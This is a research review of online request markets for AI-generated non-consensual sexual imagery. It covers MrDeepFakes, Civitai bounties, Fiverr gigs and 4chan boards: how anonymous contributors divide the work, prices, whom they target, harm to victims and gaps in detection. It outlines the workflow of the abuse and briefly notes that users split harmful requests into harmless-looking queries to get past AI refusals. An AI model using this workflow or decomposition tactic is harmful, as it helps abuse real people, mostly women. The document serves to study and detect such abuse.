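# Request markets for synthetic intimate-image abuse: how the work is divided among anonymous contributors, and what can be detected

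## What a request market for synthetic abuse is

Synthetic intimate-image abuse means making or sharing AI-generated or AI-altered sexual images or videos of a real person without their consent. Some people do this alone, using a website and a photograph. Others use a request market, which is a site or forum section where people ask strangers to make the content for money, for reputation or for free. People without the necessary skill can therefore get content made by someone with no connection to the target, the real person depicted. Researchers have not settled on a name for the abuse. NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery) covers both real and synthetic content, while SNCII, NSII and SNEACI refer to synthetic content.

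### One commission, four people

The work of making a sexual fake can be split among people who do not know each other's real names, as in this invented example. On a forum, a man names a woman who presents a regional radio programme and asks for a sexual fake of her. A second member collects photographs from her public profiles, uploads them to a file-hosting service and posts the link. A third uses the photographs to make a small model file that reproduces her face, and uploads it to a site where hobbyists share such files. A fourth downloads the file, runs it on a home computer with a general image generator, and sends the result to the first man in a private message on another service.

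The requester knows the target and the purpose and will see the result, but does not know who did the work. The person who collects the photographs has read the request, and so knows the purpose, but may never see the image. The person who makes the model file may have come from the same thread, or may have heard only that somebody wanted a model of a radio presenter. The fourth person, who generates the image, has the target's face, the instruction and the output.

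Each site has less information than the people involved. The forum has the request and the public replies but not the private message. The presenter's social media accounts record a stranger looking at public photographs, which is normal activity. The file host has a folder of clothed pictures of a woman. The model-sharing site has a file with her name on it and perhaps a few non-sexual sample images. The company that developed the image generator receives no information about any of this, and the presenter doesn't know about it until somebody shows her.

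That company can't see how its product is used because it released an open-weight model, meaning it published the model's files for anyone to download and run. (Most of the studies say "open-source".) A company that runs a generator on its own servers receives every instruction and can refuse it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) point out in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that no single body can monitor or prevent misuse after an open-weight release. They studied a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan and traced about two-thirds of the AI-generated videos there to one open-weight model.

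A general image model can draw a woman but is much worse at drawing a particular one. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can help with this. It is a small add-on file that lets an existing image model produce a new subject or style, such as a type of car or a way of painting, without changing the original model. A LoRA or any other model that reproduces one real person's appearance is a likeness model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable likeness models, most of them on a single site, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined in detail, 96% depicted women.

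The four people in the example fill three roles. The requester asks for the content and usually names or shows the target. A data gatherer collects or prepares photographs of the target for use in a generator. Someone who makes a likeness model also counts as a data gatherer, because the model is material about the target that someone else has to run. The generator operator runs the AI system that produces the image or video.

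Few real commissions need four people. The typical exchange that Cui and colleagues describe involves two: a requester who posts a photograph with a line of text, and an operator who happens to be in the thread and replies with the result. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) read a sample of 263 paid requests on MrDeepFakes, for years the largest open site for sexual deepfakes. In 31 of them, the buyer also offered the creator private or self-collected source material, and so acted as a data gatherer too. A role therefore describes what a person does in one commission, and the same person may not do it in the next. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) likewise labelled posts on 4chan and Reddit by what each one did, and let a single post count under several headings.

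### Division among people, among platforms and among queries

"Divided work" can mean three different things here, and they are easy to run together.

In the example, the work is most visibly divided among several people, whose contributions may include teaching and advertising as well as photographs and images. Medeiros and colleagues found that some people on the forums mainly answered requests for content, some mainly handed out tools and instructions, and others promoted commercial services.

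The work can be divided among platforms even when one person does all of it. That person might take photographs from one site and a model from another, then deliver the image through a third. Cui and colleagues sorted the outside links on the 4chan board into sources of models and guides, ready-made generators, file hosts, and private chat communities. 4chan and Reddit also differ, so a moderator who knew only one would get a skewed picture of the trade. In the data Medeiros and colleagues collected, the model for making these images that 4chan users mentioned most often came up 1,049 times on 4chan and 18 times on Reddit, where advertisements for finished services were more common.

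One person using one site can divide the work among several queries. Someone who expects an AI model to refuse a harmful task splits it into smaller requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Computer scientists call this task decomposition. The market studies barely cover it because their data are posts, listings and files, which don't record what users type into a hosted AI model.

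In all three cases, whoever checks one contribution sees only a fragment of the task, but the cases differ in who could see the rest. If several people work in one public thread, the forum already holds the whole exchange. If the parts are spread across four platforms, no company can see the whole task unless the platforms share records. When one user sends all the queries to one AI provider, that provider can see the whole task if it keeps its logs and reviews them together. It can't if the user splits the queries between two providers, and no provider has a log if the user runs an open-weight model at home.

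### Contributors who know the purpose and contributors who do not

The person who made the presenter's likeness model may or may not have known what it was for. There is little doubt that contributors on the 4chan board know, because the request usually states the wanted result and whoever answers has read it. It is less clear on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, where a user can post a bounty, a public request with a reward for the best submission. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) confirmed 323 bounties that asked for the likeness of a real person. Of these, 299 were classed as "safe for work", which here means that none of the example images had an adult rating from the site. Someone who wanted a portrait and someone who wanted the means of abuse could have posted the same request. The requester's purpose can't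 be determined from the label, and neither can what anyone did with the winning model.

Some contributors are even less directly involved. One of the guides circulating on the 4chan board was a general tutorial for a video model and was not designed for sexual content. Han and colleagues cite research on the core contributors to an open-source deepfake tool, who thought their best means of control was to withhold technical help from people making sexual content. These developers knew such people existed but could not identify their downloads.

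A requester can also falsely claim to be the person depicted. When one MrDeepFakes user asked for a fake supposedly of himself and promised to give consent, a moderator replied that some creators would want verification before they started. Presumably, others would not.

The distinction matters for detection because contributors who know the purpose tend to state it in a request, reply or advertisement, where a site can look for it. A photograph or model file from someone who doesn't know the purpose may contain no sign of it. A site can act on that file only by connecting it with evidence from elsewhere or by adopting a rule that ignores purpose. Civitai adopted such a rule in May 2025, when it banned models made to generate the likeness of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. This kind of rule is simpler to apply, but it also stops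 people who meant no harm.

### From Reddit's ban to the markets of 2026

Sexual deepfakes came to public attention in 2017, when a Reddit user posted fakes that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. The deepfake community first gathered on Reddit's r/deepfakes forum. On 7 February 2018, Reddit announced in a statement printed by VICE that it had rewritten its rule on what it called involuntary pornography, and it removed the forum. MrDeepFakes appeared just over a week later, according to NYU Tandon's research summary *Studying the online deepfake community*. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many of the forum's members moved there.

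The new site had little activity in its first few years, then grew fast from 2021. Han and colleagues found that by November 2023 it hosted about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. The site also had a forum where members asked for custom fakes, with 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones publicly visible. The number of public requests had more than tripled since 2021.

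Civitai introduced bounties in autumn 2023, and the earliest one Ghosh and colleagues collected dates from 15 October. Users could buy the site's virtual currency with real money and offer it as the reward. Most bounties did not involve real people, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* identified at least one that sought a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

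MrDeepFakes closed on 4 May 2025. In a notice, the site attributed the closure to data loss and to a "critical service provider" permanently ending its service (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). Days earlier, Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to post non-consensual sexual images. CBS News noted at the time that it was unclear whether the law had anything to do with the closure (*AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*).

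*From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, 2026) reports 593 gigs, or fixed-price services, for sexually explicit AI content on the freelance site Fiverr. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. This timing is consistent with closures elsewhere pushing the trade onto Fiverr, but the researchers did not follow any seller from one site to another. Not every gig is a case of abuse. Features that could produce a fake of a real person were offered in 82.8% of gigs, while 1.4% required photographs of a real person.

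Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos posted openly on the 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026, and 55.8% of them depicted people who were not celebrities. That percentage is approximate because it comes from an automated classifier that was right on 88 of 100 test images. Some of the apparent shift towards private people must come from a difference in rules, since MrDeepFakes required targets to be celebrities, though it enforced this badly, and the 4chan board had no such requirement.

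### What it does to the people targeted

Estimates of how many people experience this abuse depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in which over 14% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. That wording also covers threats and older kinds of photo editing. Dawoud and colleagues cite a ten-country survey of more than 16,000 people in which 2.2% reported being victims of synthetic intimate imagery.

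For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been targeted, 11 of them women. The sample is too small to show how common any effect is. The interviewees described anxiety, depression and shame, and several had withdrawn from social media or from company. They could not find out who had copies or be sure that every copy was gone. One woman's manager had followed a fake subscription page in her name, believing it was her side business.

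When people believed the images were real, the target was worse off because she had to prove they were fake, a burden that victims of leaked real photographs do not face. "How do I prove that's not me?" one woman asked, thinking of a police interview. The man responsible had sent her the images, telling her that they were of her and that nobody else would know the difference.

Synthetic intimate images harm their targets even when viewers know they are fake. Han and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that viewers often know and do not care, and that targets suffer emotional, reputational and financial damage however realistic the material is. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) describes a journalist whose opponents circulated a fabricated video of her in retaliation for her outspokenness. Few people believed it, but rape threats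 still followed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that people often keep their first emotional response to an image, so exposing it as fake may not repair the target's reputation.

Mahr and other scholars therefore hold that the main wrong is making and circulating a sexual image of someone without their consent, and that deception, where it occurs, is a further injury. The philosopher Claire Benn argues that creating the image is enough to wrong the person depicted. If she is right, the fourth person in the invented commission wronged the radio presenter before sending the private message, whether or not the requester ever opened it.

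## Four market designs and what researchers could observe

A man who wanted a sexual fake of the radio presenter would have used a different process on each of the four markets that researchers have measured. On MrDeepFakes, he would have posted a request and waited for sellers to answer. On Civitai, he would have offered a reward and waited for entries. On Fiverr, where sellers advertise first, he would have chosen a seller from a catalogue. On 4chan, he could have posted her photograph in a thread and hoped that a reader with a generator would respond.

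Researchers know a good deal about what people request on MrDeepFakes, Civitai and 4chan, where requesters post first and leave most of the public evidence. On Fiverr, sellers post first, so researchers know what they offer but very little about what buyers ask for. Most of the measurements come from five studies.

| Study | Market | What the researchers collected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MrDeepFakes | 43,350 forum posts, including 830 paid requests, of which they coded 263 by hand; details of 42,986 videos | Crawled October and November 2023 |
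| Ghosh and colleagues | Civitai | 4,847 bounties | 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025 |
| Dawoud and colleagues | Fiverr | 1,838 gigs: 810 from targeted searches and 1,028 from ordinary categories | Snapshot in November 2025 |
| Medeiros and colleagues | 4chan and Reddit | 282,154 posts on 4chan; 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit | 9 June to 21 November 2025 |
| Cui and colleagues | 4chan | 3,661 threads containing 80,366 posts | 27 January to 8 March 2026 |

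MrDeepFakes has closed, so everything about it here is history. Civitai's figures predate its site-wide ban on likeness models.

### The paid request forum

A new account on MrDeepFakes came with two pseudonymous profiles, one on the video site and one on the forum. New members did not have to confirm an email address, and the operators told them they did not need to give real details. To request a video, a member opened a thread in the paid or unpaid section, usually naming the target and sometimes linking to her social media accounts.

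Sellers replied in the thread, but often only to say they had sent a private message. Han and colleagues found that 15% of paid requests asked for private contact from the start, through the forum's own messages or an outside service such as email or Telegram. Most price negotiation happened in private. Sellers also advertised on the video site, so some commissions may never have appeared in a public thread. A quarter of the roughly 32,000 videos with a description gave contact details or invited private messages.

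The site offered creators a "verified" badge, which gave buyers a reason to trust anonymous sellers. Creators could apply if their account was at least 30 days old and had no warnings from moderators, and if they had three videos online and could show how they worked. The badge certified that its 488 holders made their own videos, but not that the people in those videos had consented. Verified creators could also earn money on the site and skip the review that, according to the administrators, delayed everyone else's videos by several days.

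The site's written rules required each request to name its target, who had to be a celebrity. The site defined a celebrity as someone with more than 200,000 followers on TikTok, or 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch. The rules prohibited fakes of children. They also prohibited showing celebrities "in a negative manner", with rape scenes, abuse and humiliation as examples, so the operators evidently did not consider a sexual fake negative in itself.

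The celebrity threshold might not have protected a regional radio presenter, even though she would probably have fallen below it. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the videos and found that 271 fell far short of the threshold. A search for violent and abusive material returned 1,017 videos.

The site sold tokens and took payment in Bitcoin through an outside processor. The smallest bundle was 100 tokens for $1.99. Members could spend tokens on donations, technical help and downloads, for which creators charged between $2 and $32. Creators could also take Bitcoin directly, and many video descriptions linked to mainstream payment and subscription services.

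The total amount of money involved is unclear. The researchers checked 292 Bitcoin addresses that uploaders had published for donations and found that a fifth had received at least $1,000, but they could not tell which payments were related to deepfakes. They decided against tracing the token sales because they would have had to buy tokens, which would have given the site money.

### The bounty board

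To post a request, or bounty, on Civitai, a user writes a title and description, uploads example images, sets a deadline and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which costs a dollar per 1,000. Other users compete by submitting entries, and the requester can reward one or several. The page shows the requester's account name, and accounts persist, so Ghosh and colleagues could count how many bounties each account had posted. Of the bounties they collected, 84.1% had ended in an award and 14.4% had expired.

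Requesters asked for LoRAs in 2,984 bounties and for images in 1,475, so a request for a model of the presenter's face would have been the most common type on the board. On MrDeepFakes the buyer normally received a finished video, whereas someone who has a LoRA can run it as often as they like or pass it on. Any sexual image of the presenter would be made later, perhaps on a home computer, and the bounty page would not record it.

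During the study period, Civitai changed its rules on bounties for depictions of real people. It at first allowed them, with a notice on many that permitted only work-safe images and non-commercial use and gave the person depicted a way to request removal. It banned these bounties between 17 and 22 August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that some, including sexual ones, were still on the site when they wrote their paper.

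Each bounty has a public comment section, where some requesters discussed paying extra entrants unofficially. The site's public data do not include those payments. The study also did not cover private messages, so it is unknown how often requesters and contributors settled the details in private.

### The freelance catalogue

On Fiverr, a transaction starts with the seller's listing, called a gig. Each gig shows a description, samples of work, one or more fixed-price packages, customer reviews, and the seller's country, joining date and rank on the site. Anyone can read all this without an account. Fiverr reports 3.5 million active buyers and more than 700 categories of service, so people who sell sexual AI content are listed alongside logo designers and illustrators.

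The page names no target because the seller writes it before any buyer arrives. Dawoud and colleagues describe one gig, priced from $15, that offered realistic AI images of a person and let the customer supply a reference photograph. The seller asked customers to send a private message for adult versions. If the man in the example had used this gig, he would have sent the presenter's name and photograph in that message, and the public page would not have changed. A researcher can see from the page that the seller was willing to make sexual images and had the means to copy a face, but not whether anyone ever ordered images of a real woman.

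The researchers report that Fiverr prohibits adult images and sexual services, including AI-generated ones, and separately bans deepfakes and sexual impersonations made with AI. They judged that 87.6% of the 593 sexual gigs broke these policies. A gig can break them without harming anyone, for example if an adult performer orders synthetic images of herself to sell to her own subscribers. Consent separates that order from abuse, but Dawoud and colleagues point out that no system exists for checking that a photograph belongs to the person who sends it.

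The team found the 593 gigs by searching for sexual services, going through the index of pages that Fiverr publishes for search engines, and following links to related gigs. For comparison, they took gigs from three AI categories and from logo design, where 32 of 1,028 offered sexual AI content. The study shows that the trade is easy to find for someone who looks for it, but because the 593 gigs are not a random sample, it can't show what share of Fiverr's business the trade makes up.

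### The anonymous thread

4chan has no sellers' pages and no accounts in the usual sense. The requester usually posts first, but sometimes the generator operator does. Cui and colleagues quote a thread in which an operator listed three sexual effects, without prices, and told each person to post one picture, choose an effect and wait for a video before asking again.

On 4chan, posts appear under the name "Anonymous" unless the writer chooses another. Anonymous posts made up 91% of those on the adult request board that Cui and colleagues studied and over 95% of those in the threads that Medeiros and colleagues collected. This limits what researchers can conclude about how the work is divided. They could follow one pseudonym from thread to thread on MrDeepFakes, but on 4chan one person might ask for a fake, supply more photographs and later answer somebody else's request, and the public record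 would look like the work of three people. 4chan itself is better able to link these posts, because it logs the IP addresses from which people post.

Most exchanges on the board involve no payment. Cui and colleagues call it a non-commercial community, but add that some operators use their free work as a portfolio. These operators put contact details in their posts or chosen names and take commissions elsewhere, usually for a fee. Medeiros and colleagues labelled nine of their 282,154 posts as containing a Bitcoin link. This is consistent with a mostly free exchange, although a deal made in an outside chat would leave no such link on 4chan.

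4chan has no private messages, so users have to leave the site to talk privately. Medeiros and colleagues counted 1,130 posts that mentioned Telegram and 547 that mentioned an encrypted messaging app that asks for no identifying information. Together these are well under 1% of posts, but mentions are a poor guide to traffic because one invitation can bring in many people. Some users wrote that they kept more extreme material for private groups because they believed the law did not cover sharing there.

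The board had no rule about celebrities, so the man could have asked for the presenter openly. Threads for private chat groups seem to be against the rules, since one user complained that moderators left them up for hours despite a ban.

The two 4chan studies covered different boards. Medeiros and colleagues followed a single long-running discussion, which its members restarted in a new thread whenever the old one filled up. They analysed only the text of archived copies. Their data end on 21 November 2025, when the group moved to a board whose archives forbade automated collection. That board appears to be the one Cui and colleagues later crawled. Cui and colleagues' data begin two months later, cover the whole board and include images and videos. The studies differ widely on whom requesters target and how often they get an answer, and some of that disagreement must come from the differences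 in setting and method.

Medeiros and colleagues also collected posts from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, but much of the material concerned fictional characters, and the posts were too varied for the method they had used on 4chan. They therefore counted only the 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial app for making sexual fakes. The Reddit half of their study measures advertising and provides little evidence of how people there ask one another for content.

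### Prices

The average of $87.50 for a custom video on MrDeepFakes is based on little data. Han and colleagues searched 2,863 paid requests and replies for currency symbols and found 184 posts, of which 58 had a usable price after they removed spam and irrelevant posts. Of the 263 sampled requests they read closely, only 11 stated what the buyer would pay. All these figures are offers or asking prices, and people may have agreed on different sums in private.

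Prices ranged from $1 to $1,500, but neither extreme is a good guide to typical prices. The $1 offer was for a one-minute video and excluded one type of scene. The $1,500 figure was a moderator's guess at what a film-effects specialist would charge to make a scene by hand that the moderator thought AI could not produce. About a third of the quoted prices were $100 or more. Buyers said they would pay extra for several targets in one video, for difficult camera angles, and for male targets, because material for faking men was scarcer. One moderator warned buyers that they could not get good quality for $10 to $50, but this is weak evidence about what cheaper sellers could do because the moderator also sold videos on the site.

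Rewards on Civitai were much smaller. Ghosh and colleagues found that bounties classed as "not safe for work" paid $6.00 on average and the rest $5.30, and that the recorded rewards totaled about $27,000. The researchers call these figures noisy lower bounds because requesters also mentioned unofficial payments in the comments. The averages cover every kind of bounty, with no separate figure for those that asked for a real person's likeness.

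Median prices on Fiverr were between $10 and $25 for both sexual gigs and ordinary AI work. The most expensive sexual package cost $600, while the maximum in the comparison categories ranged from $800 to $1,800. Dawoud and colleagues estimated each gig's income by adding its number of reviews to its pending orders and multiplying the total by the price of its cheapest package. The median estimate for sexual gigs with at least one sale was $60. This method misses customers who left no review and understates income from those who chose a more expensive package. More than half of the sexual gigs had no recorded sale, but many were only a few months old.

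Companies whose apps were advertised on Reddit gave users credits for bringing in customers, and two-thirds of the posts and comments that Medeiros and colleagues counted carried a referral link. Some users agreed to click on each other's links so that both would earn credits. These users publicised the app whether or not they cared about its success.

The figures of $87.50 in 2023, perhaps $15 in 2025 and nothing in 2026 do not show that the price of a fake fell, because they are for different products. The MrDeepFakes price was for a finished video, most Civitai rewards were for a model file, and the cheapest Fiverr package might contain a few still images of an invented person. Even within MrDeepFakes, Han and colleagues could not determine whether prices had changed, though they quote a forum leader who complained that AI had made fakes quicker to produce and harder to make money from.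 A safer conclusion is that none of these markets was expensive enough to put off many requesters.

### What public data miss

Private deals are the largest gap in what researchers could observe. Of the 707 people who posted requests on MrDeepFakes, over 90% did so only once. Perhaps most of them wanted a single video, or, as Han and colleagues suggest, buyers who had found a good seller went back to him privately. If they did, the 830 paid threads are closer to a count of first contacts than of commissions. Researchers may also be missing private deals on 4chan, where an operator's free replies could lead to paid work in chats they have not joined.

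Researchers can't easily close this gap. The teams that studied MrDeepFakes and Fiverr collected only publicly accessible data and did not contact sellers or buyers. A researcher who wanted to see the private half of a commission would have to pose as a customer and might pay for the abuse of a real person.

Deleted material is also missing from the data, which can distort the findings. On MrDeepFakes, 1,948 of the video addresses no longer worked, mostly because the creators had asked for deletion, apparently to keep only their best work on display. On Civitai and Fiverr, each team saw only the pages that were public when it collected its data, so the counts exclude any bounties or gigs that moderators had already removed. The studies can therefore show that prohibited listings survived, but not what proportion the moderators caught.

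All five studies mainly cover English-language sites or sections. Han and colleagues left the Russian and French areas of MrDeepFakes out of their analysis, and the searches on Fiverr used English terms. Yet 11% of the most frequently depicted people on MrDeepFakes were Korean, and two uploaders there specialised in Latin American women. Demand exists outside the English-speaking world, and there may be request markets in other languages that these studies missed.

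The data also do not show what happened to the content afterwards. The Civitai and Fiverr studies did not look at what contributors made in response to a bounty or an order. Cui and colleagues could examine the finished images and videos on 4chan, but the thread would look the same whether a requester kept a saved file, sent it to the target's colleagues or used it to threaten her.

Companies can see some of this information even though researchers can't. A site that runs its own messaging service or sells its own currency can keep records of messages and purchases that never appear on a public page. The operators of MrDeepFakes had little reason to look at such records, but Fiverr's and Civitai's records could help them enforce their rules.

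## Requesters: what they ask for, whom they target and what they receive

### What a request contains

A requester has to tell a stranger who the target is and what the fake should show. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, requests usually included a photograph and a line of text. Some only named a well-known person, and some in threads devoted to one type of fake contained only a photograph. The researchers identified 16,876 requests, about a fifth of all posts on the board.

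Many buyers on MrDeepFakes also told sellers where to find material, for example by listing the target's films. In the sample that Han and colleagues read, 96.2% of paid requests were for sexual videos. A few buyers wanted a non-sexual fake, a model or a set of images. About 12% specified high quality, but only 1.9% said how soon they wanted the video. Twelve buyers asked to see a seller's earlier work, and 13 asked for several videos or promised more business if they liked the first.

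The site's rules required a name, yet 10.9% of the requests were deliberately vague about the target. Some of these buyers may have planned to give the name in a private message. Eight buyers said the target was not a celebrity. One of the eight described a girl they liked, and another described their partner. Moderators left these two requests up, and verified creators offered to fulfil them.

Requests rarely explain what the requester will do with the fake, and a photograph alone does not show whether the requester knows the woman in it. Some operators on 4chan asked for this information. Cui and colleagues quote two who said they were more likely to choose a request if it included the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. A requester who complies publicly links a real person's name and face to a demand for sexual images of her, even if nobody makes them.

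### Why buyers said they wanted a fake

Han and colleagues inferred motives from the wording of the requests, so their results describe what buyers chose to reveal. In 23.7% of requests, the buyer linked the request to their own sexual pleasure, for example through sexual remarks about the target. Two buyers wrote about a public figure as if they were close to her.

Other buyers wanted power over the target. The researchers give examples but no count. One buyer hoped a fake would "humble" a woman with a big ego, and others wanted scenes of pain or punishment. Sellers offered to fulfil all these requests, and nobody reprimanded the buyers.

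In 7% of requests, the buyer presented the video as a benefit to other members, often because the site had nothing similar. Ten requests described fakes as art or their makers as artists. Han and colleagues consider this a motive that earlier classifications of online abuse had missed. The claimed benefit to members may partly be a sales pitch, since the promise of a large audience gives a creator more reason to accept the job.

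Researchers at NYU Tandon read discussions on the forum from 2018 to 2021 and found some members defending sexual deepfakes as a new art form, as harmless, or as no different from older photo editing. Others thought it was wrong to make them without consent.

Most requests fitted neither of the two motives that Han and colleagues counted. Buyers could get an offer without giving a motive, and anyone who planned to threaten the target had reason not to say so. The researchers argue that, because most buyers did not know their targets personally, revenge explains little of the demand on MrDeepFakes. That argument is weaker for boards where people request fakes of private individuals.

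### Whom they target

Women are the main targets on every site where researchers have counted. Of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues looked up on MrDeepFakes, 95.3% were women. More than half were actors, 30% were musicians and only 43 people were political figures. The ten most frequent targets each appeared in 400 to 900 videos, but over 40% of all targets on the site appeared in just one.

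On Civitai, 289 of the 323 bounties for a real person's likeness were for women, 31 for men, one for a non-binary person, and two for several people or nobody in particular. Actors were again the largest group, followed by influencers and people who work in the sex industry. Ghosh and colleagues classed 24 of these bounties as "not safe for work" and the other 299 as "safe for work".

The figure of 24 is probably too low. The researchers used an AI model to find likely cases, and a person then checked them and removed mistaken matches. The model received both text and pictures for bounties without adult example images, but only text for the others, because it would not process very explicit pictures. It could therefore have missed an explicit bounty that showed a real woman without naming her, and the human check could not recover missed cases.

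Some requests involve children. Han and colleagues found one on MrDeepFakes that appeared to ask for sexual images of two boys. Nobody replied publicly, and moderators did not remove it. In the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, automated labelling flagged 4,153 posts of all kinds (1.5%) as referring to minors. The researchers say most of these described adult public figures as under age or concerned people close to the age of majority. They reported the discussion to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

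### How concentrated the requests are

A minority of requesters on Civitai posted most of the bounties for real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that the most active 20% posted about 56% of them. The researchers also calculated a Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally something is distributed. It is 0 if everyone posts the same number of requests and approaches 1 if one person in a large group posts them all. If *n* people post requests and person *i* posts *xᵢ* of them, the coefficient is:

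G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Suppose four people post one request each and a fifth posts six. The fifth person's total differs from each of the others by five, and the other four totals are equal. The Gini formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 2 × 4 × 5 = 40. The denominator is 2 × 5 people × 10 requests = 100, which gives a coefficient of 0.40. If each person had posted two requests, the coefficient would be 0.

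Civitai's bounties for real people had a coefficient of 0.45, so they were distributed slightly more unequally than in the example. The coefficient was 0.41 for all "safe for work" bounties and 0.37 for all "not safe for work" ones, so requests for real people were only modestly more concentrated than other requests. The calculation includes only people who posted at least one bounty of the relevant kind. The less active 80% of requesters posted about 44% of the bounties for real people, and a site that watched only its most frequent requesters would miss these.

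Public requests on MrDeepFakes were less concentrated because few buyers posted more than one. If the 707 buyers posted all 830 paid requests, the most active fifth accounted for about 32% of them. Concentration may have been higher if buyers arranged later purchases in private.

### Have requesters moved from celebrities to private people?

Cui and colleagues report that non-celebrities made up 55.8% of targets on the 4chan board, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. They conclude that the abuse has spread from public figures to people in users' own social circles. The 55.8% figure is reasonably well supported, but the comparison with earlier studies is not.

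The 4.7% appears only in the abstract of their paper, without a source. Two of the main earlier studies they cite contain a similar number, but it is not the share of non-celebrities in either. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, 4.7% is the share of models from one family of image generators whose names advertised sexual content. Han and colleagues found that 95.3% of the people they looked up were women, so 4.7% were not. But their introduction describes the 95.3% as "women actors and musicians", and a reader could assume the rest were not famous. The figure may have come from this, in which case it describes gender rather than fame.

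Han and colleagues themselves put the share of targets who fell far below the site's celebrity threshold at 14%. They think this is probably too low because they checked only the more frequently depicted half of the targets, although some people may have deleted their accounts after fakes of them appeared. The 14% included 38 Guatemalan newscasters with few or no followers, who appeared in more than 300 videos from two uploaders.

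Older studies found even fewer private people among the targets, partly because of where their samples came from. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2019 study in which 99% of the targets on deepfake pornography sites were female entertainers. The researchers at NYU Tandon examined 455 people whose facesets (prepared collections of face images) had been discussed on MrDeepFakes. All were public figures, but the sample came from a section of the forum called "Celebrity Facesets".

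MrDeepFakes' rules allowed only fakes of celebrities, so a buyer who wanted a fake of a colleague had reason to hide this or go elsewhere. On the 4chan board, at least one operator refused to make fakes of celebrities, so the mix of targets there reflects what operators would accept as well as what requesters wanted.

The share of targets who are private individuals can differ greatly between studies, even within 4chan. In the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied in 2025, they labelled 6,098 posts as requesting celebrities and only 190 as requesting private individuals. Private individuals were the targets in 3% of these labelled posts, compared with 74.75% of the targets in the requests that Cui and colleagues identified a few months later. However, Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text, and a requester who wants a fake of a colleague is likely to post her photograph without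 saying who she is. At least 11,000 of the 17,702 requests for content in their data had neither label. The true share could therefore be far above 3%, but the discussion did seem to focus on celebrities.

Cui and colleagues counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as celebrities, while MrDeepFakes required 100,000 on Instagram. A woman with 50,000 Instagram followers would be a celebrity under the first definition but not the second. If the first definition had been applied strictly, the 55.8% would be an underestimate by the standards of MrDeepFakes. However, the classifier judged people by their faces and the setting of the photograph and did not look up follower counts, so it might well have failed to identify her as a celebrity. It would probably have missed the regional radio presenter too.

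The studies also counted different things, since the 14% is a share of people and the 55.8% is a share of images and videos. Cui and colleagues found 2,700 celebrities, who appeared in about four items each on average. They say each private person appeared in only a few items. If private individuals averaged fewer than four items each, they made up more than 55.8% of the people targeted.

The classifier mislabelled 12 of 100 test images, but the researchers do not report in which direction. If all 12 were celebrities it failed to recognise, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44%. Because the test used only 100 images, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 20%, which would lower the share to about 36% if all the errors were of this kind. If the errors were instead non-celebrities labelled as celebrities, the share would be above 55.8%, but this seems less likely because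 the classifier used the celebrity label only when it was confident. Even 36% is far more than 14%, so classifier errors alone cannot explain the gap.

Private people were therefore a large share of the targets on this board, and perhaps the majority. It is less clear how many of them knew the requester. The classifier can show that a woman is probably not famous, but it can't distinguish the requester's sister from a stranger whose photograph he found online. The evidence that requesters choose people they know comes from individual posts, and nobody has counted how often they do.

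It is also unclear how much the choice of targets has changed over time. There is a good technical reason to expect a shift, because older face-swapping tools worked best with thousands of images of the target, which are easier to find for an actress than for a neighbour, while newer tools can work from one photograph. Non-celebrities made up 60.3% of the targets in videos on the 4chan board and 53.5% in images, and Cui and colleagues attribute this difference to tools that animate a single picture. But they also argue that earlier studies overlooked private targets because fakes of them rarely spread beyond the original thread. If so, such fakes may already have been common when those studies found few of them. To measure the shift, researchers would need to apply the same method to the same site at two times, which none of these studies did.

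### How often requesters get what they ask for

Published figures for the share of requests that receive an answer range from 0.4% to 94.7%, mostly because research teams counted different things.

| Where | What counted as an answer | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, paid requests | Any public reply | 94.7% |
| MrDeepFakes, unpaid requests | Any public reply | 72.9% |
| 4chan discussion, 2025 | Any interaction with the post | 41.6% |
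| 4chan request board, 2026 | A sexual fake in the same thread that seemed to show the same person | 22.6% |
| 4chan discussion, 2025 | A reply that contained shared media | 0.4% |

On MrDeepFakes, a reply was often just an invitation to discuss a sale in private, so the 94.7% reply rate shows only that buyers could almost always attract some interest. Half of the paid requests that got a reply had one within 16 hours, and one seller replied to 531 requests. Han and colleagues could not measure how many buyers received a video, because sellers delivered in private.

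Buyers occasionally returned to the thread to confirm a delivery. The person who requested a fake of a partner thanked the seller for finishing it within a week from just a few photographs. The gap between replies and deliveries is easier to see in requests for new facesets on the same forum, because members often posted those files publicly. Of 326 such requests, 39.6% received a reply and only 8% a link to a file-sharing site.

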